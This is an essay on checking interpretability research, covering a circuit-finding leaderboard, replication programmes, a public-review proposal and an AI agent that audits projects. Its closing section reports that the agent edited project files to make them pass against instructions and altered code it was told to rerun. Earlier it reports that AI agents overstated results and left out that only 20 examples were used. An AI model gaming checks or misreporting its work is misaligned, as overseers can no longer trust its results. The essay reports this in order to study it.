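Some of the distance scores, where zero is perfect, show why a common test is useful:

| Method | GPT-2 Small, IOI | Qwen-2.5, IOI | Llama 3.1, multiple choice |
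|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuit | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Best existing method | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Improved edge selection | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Combination of four methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | not entered |
| Path scoring | 0.02 | 0.57 | not entered |

Path scoring, which traces whole routes through a model instead of single connections, matched the best result on GPT-2 Small. On the same task in Qwen-2.5, it scored much closer to a random circuit than to the best existing method. A newcomer who tested it only on GPT-2 Small, the usual beginner's model, would not have seen this weakness. Improved edge selection was strong on most tasks but did badly on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, though that test had only 50 private questions.

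The combination of four methods had the best performance scores, so Arad and colleagues found no clear winner. The edge selection team had noticed that some connections seemed to help the model in one sample of the data and hurt it in another, the same instability that Méloux and colleagues measured in 2026. The team dropped those connections, which may explain why its circuits behaved more like the whole model.

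The fourth team entered two methods for a different problem, finding where a model stores a known variable such as a city's country. The test swaps the supposed variable between two inputs and checks whether the answer changes as predicted. For countries in Llama 3.1, the new methods had an average success rate of 70 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for distributed alignment search.

Both methods pass activations through a flexible non-linear transformation during training. Arad and colleagues warn that highly flexible transformations could find any variable, even one the model does not contain. Powerful probes have the same problem. The private test set does not prevent it, because a transformation that has learned to compute the variable itself may also work on new examples. Arad and colleagues ask for more controls, and an obvious one would be to run the same methods on a network with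 random weights.

The leaderboard can only check methods that people enter. Only four teams entered, while the NeurIPS workshop received 320 papers that year. Some of those teams covered only a few models and tasks, perhaps because they lacked computing power or time.

### Replications

A replication examines one published claim rather than comparing methods as a benchmark does. In a LessWrong discussion of why AI safety replications are rare, a researcher behind the study of faithfulness scores by Miller and colleagues said that rerunning a paper's original code usually reproduces its numbers easily. Rewriting the experiment from scratch takes far longer, the researcher said, but is much more likely to expose bugs and poor design choices. The researcher thought that many AI safety papers contain important unnoticed bugs and that there is little reward for finding them. Miller and colleagues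 did their work mainly because of a software library.

*Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* recommends the slower kind. The team would build each experiment exactly as the paper describes it and see whether the results match. It would then ask further questions:

- Do the claims survive a statistical test?
- Does the effect appear in only one model or family of models?
- Does the code reveal limitations that the paper leaves out?
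- Did the authors compare their method with a baseline, and did they implement the baseline properly?

In the plan, zroe1 expects most replications to find two minor problems at most, and thinks that influential papers are rarely just wrong. zroe1 also argues that a team told to find bad papers will find some. The tone is milder than in zroe1's earlier post about failed replications. The plan would not show how common serious errors are, because it does not choose papers at random. One of its five selection criteria is that a paper seems unlikely to replicate. That is a sensible way to spend a small budget, but the share of failures would overstate the share in the whole field.

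One commenter doubted that a special team was necessary, because people examine important results anyway and AI companies may replicate techniques before using them. zroe1 replied that outsiders do not see what companies find, and that waiting until a result becomes central lets other researchers build on it before anyone has checked it. When asked for a paper that an early replication would have helped, zroe1 named a Redwood Research project on adversarial training. Redwood's own researchers had already admitted that parts of their original account were misleading, so the example is better evidence that errors need correcting than that a separate team is needed to correct them.

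Money may not be the largest obstacle to checking papers. In the earlier post, zroe1 estimated that a junior researcher could check a paper in 10 to 25 hours, and that a small team could check most of the important safety papers for about $200,000 a year. One commenter said they would probably give at least $100,000 to such an organisation.

Second Look Research ran a replication fellowship in summer 2026. Its fellows found incomplete code, settings that differed from those in the papers, and experiments whose code the authors had never released. Several of their results extended old experiments to new models. For example, Google's findings on whether people can monitor a model's written reasoning also held for GPT-5.5. Most of the projects test how models behave, and the one closest to interpretability tests whether models can control their internal states, so the fellowship has so far added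 little evidence about circuits or feature labels.

The organisation now plans to have one part-time undergraduate rerun its replicated experiments when companies release new models, at a cost of up to about $5,000 per paper. This work would suit a newcomer, who would start from working code and a known result, with a more experienced colleague reading the conclusions before publication. The fellows sometimes spent longer writing up a replication than programming it. A commenter warned that a new model may have been trained on the original paper and become suspicious when it meets the same scenario.

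Companies sometimes publish replications too. Goodfire lists one from June 2025 that applied circuit tracing, a method for following a model's computation step by step, to a simple mechanism. Researchers already knew the mechanism, so they could check the method's result against it.

### Continuous public review

Lan and colleagues want to give replications, criticisms and negative results a permanent home. Their proposal, which the Association for Computational Linguistics published in July 2026, has three parts:

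- A public platform where people can post these results, continue each other's unfinished work and comment on any paper at any time. It would supplement peer review.
- Guidelines that grow out of the discussions. Someone might propose a test for circuits on its own page, and others would argue for or against it with evidence. Editors could revise the page as methods change.
- Tools that link each claim to the experiments, assumptions and other claims it depends on. If one of these turned out to be false, the tool would lower its estimate of the claim and alert anyone following it.

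Suppose a post claims that a certain feature makes a model refuse harmful requests. The claim depends on three things: the label is accurate, changing the feature changes the refusals, and the change does not switch on a path that the model never normally uses. If reviewers give these probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and treat them as independent, the probability that all three hold is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.50

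Someone then shows that the change probably does switch on an unused path, so the last figure falls to 0.1 and the total to about 0.07. Every later post that relies on the claim also becomes doubtful. Lan and colleagues suggest a more elaborate form of logic, with people verifying its output. The starting figures would still be judgements, and a reader could easily mistake 0.50 for a measurement.

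The tracing would help most with influential early examples. If the car and dog circuit had been linked to the later claims that relied on it, a critic could have seen how much depended on a single case.

Lan and colleagues cite a precedent for their guidelines in biology, where minimum reporting rules list what researchers should publish about gene-activity experiments so that others can interpret and repeat them. They want their own rules to be equally modest, and they warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigor. An author can truthfully tick "compared with a baseline" after choosing one that nobody would use in practice. One of the four NeurIPS papers that Casper examined would have passed that check, although it compared its method only with a random baseline.

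According to the proposal, the platform had no users when it was published. The hope is that researchers will contribute in order to build a public record of their reviews and replications, as programmers do with code. That record will attract people only if employers care about it, and Nanda's advice to newcomers suggests that employers currently look for papers.

### Research by AI agents

AI agents can now produce interpretability projects faster than people can review them, but they can also do some of the checking. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, describe MechEvalAgent, a system built on Anthropic's Claude Code that examines a project's code and data along with its written report. It makes three kinds of check:

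- Coherence. It compares the plan, the code and the results with the conclusions.
- Reproducibility. It runs the code, then repeats the study without access to the original report. A separate agent compares the two sets of results.
- Generalisability. It tests whether the findings hold for a new model, new data or a related task.

The researchers tried it on 30 interpretability projects. AI agents produced 20 of them, half repeating established studies and half exploring open questions, and people wrote the other ten. More than 90 per cent of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80 per cent had at least one coherence failure.

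These rates combine the two groups, but they still imply a minimum number of failures among the human projects. More than 90 per cent of 30 projects is at least 28, so even if all 20 of the agents' projects failed on reproducibility, at least eight of the ten human ones did too. By the same reasoning, at least four of the human projects had a coherence failure.

The figures are less bad than they sound, because a project counted as failing if it failed just one check. If a project faced eight independent checks and had a 25 per cent chance of failing each, it would fail at least one about 90 per cent of the time. The researchers also ran the system three times and recorded a failure if any run found one. Some failures were minor, such as errors that an AI agent had made early in its work and then fixed.

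Other errors undermined the conclusions. In a study of how a model completes acronyms, an AI agent reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that its code used only the first 20 examples. MechEvalAgent used the full dataset and got 0.72. The human judge found nothing wrong with that project. In another project, an agent wrote that its results "strongly" supported a circuit for the IOI task, although the circuit retained −4.2 per cent of the model's performance. In a third, disabling the proposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of disabling random parts of the model. People made different mistakes, such as in one human-written project that described probe experiments and tests against attacks but did not include the code for either.

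To test MechEvalAgent, three of the paper's authors went through the same list by hand, with one judge for each project. They found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of those, plus 51 that they had missed. If all 138 were real, the system caught 86 per cent of them and the human judges caught 63 per cent. One of the 20 failures that only the human judges noticed was a figure that an AI agent had presented as an average over a whole task, when it came from translation alone. The same authors rated the system's judgements highly, but ratings from outside judges would have been more convincing.

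The full system, which ran the code, agreed with the human judges more than 80 per cent of the time. Versions that read only the report, or that could see the code but not run it, averaged about 45 per cent. A workshop reviewer who reads eight pages is in much the same position as the version that read only the report, and could not have seen that the acronym study used only 20 examples.

People could also do these checks, but they would need more time. The judges spent an average of 2.2 hours on each project, and often more than 3.35 hours on the human-written ones. MechEvalAgent took about an hour for a human-written project and usually less than half an hour for one written by an agent. At 3.35 hours each, checking all 801 submissions to the 2026 workshop would take people about 2,700 hours, or nearly seven hours for each of 400 reviewers. That is a lot to ask, but it might be possible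 if authors supplied working code.

The system also has faults. In early runs it sometimes edited a project's files so that the project would pass, although its instructions forbade this. The researchers restricted its access to the files and tracked every change, but it still occasionally altered code it was supposed to rerun exactly. It also tended to be lenient when the evidence was unclear. Bai and colleagues noticed informally that it found more problems without a checklist, which supports the warning from Lan and colleagues. Bai and colleagues think people remain better at judging whether work is new and important, so the system offers little protection against rediscovery. In a talk, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, one of its developers said that they do not know how to evaluate such an evaluator, and that human reviewers disagree about what it means for a finding to generalise.

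Conferences have not settled whether reviewers may use such tools. NeurIPS's *Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026) bans that track's reviewers from using any language model or AI agent, partly to keep submissions confidential, while the main track was testing approved AI support. Authors can avoid the confidentiality problem by running a system like MechEvalAgent on their own work before they submit it. Newcomers without a supervisor would probably benefit most.

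Since October 2026, arXiv has accepted no more than two papers a month from each submitter. This limit can stop one person from using AI to flood the site, but it applies whether or not the papers are right. Someone can still submit two careless papers a month, and a careful researcher with three finished papers has to wait. A typical newcomer submits one or two papers a year and will never reach the limit.
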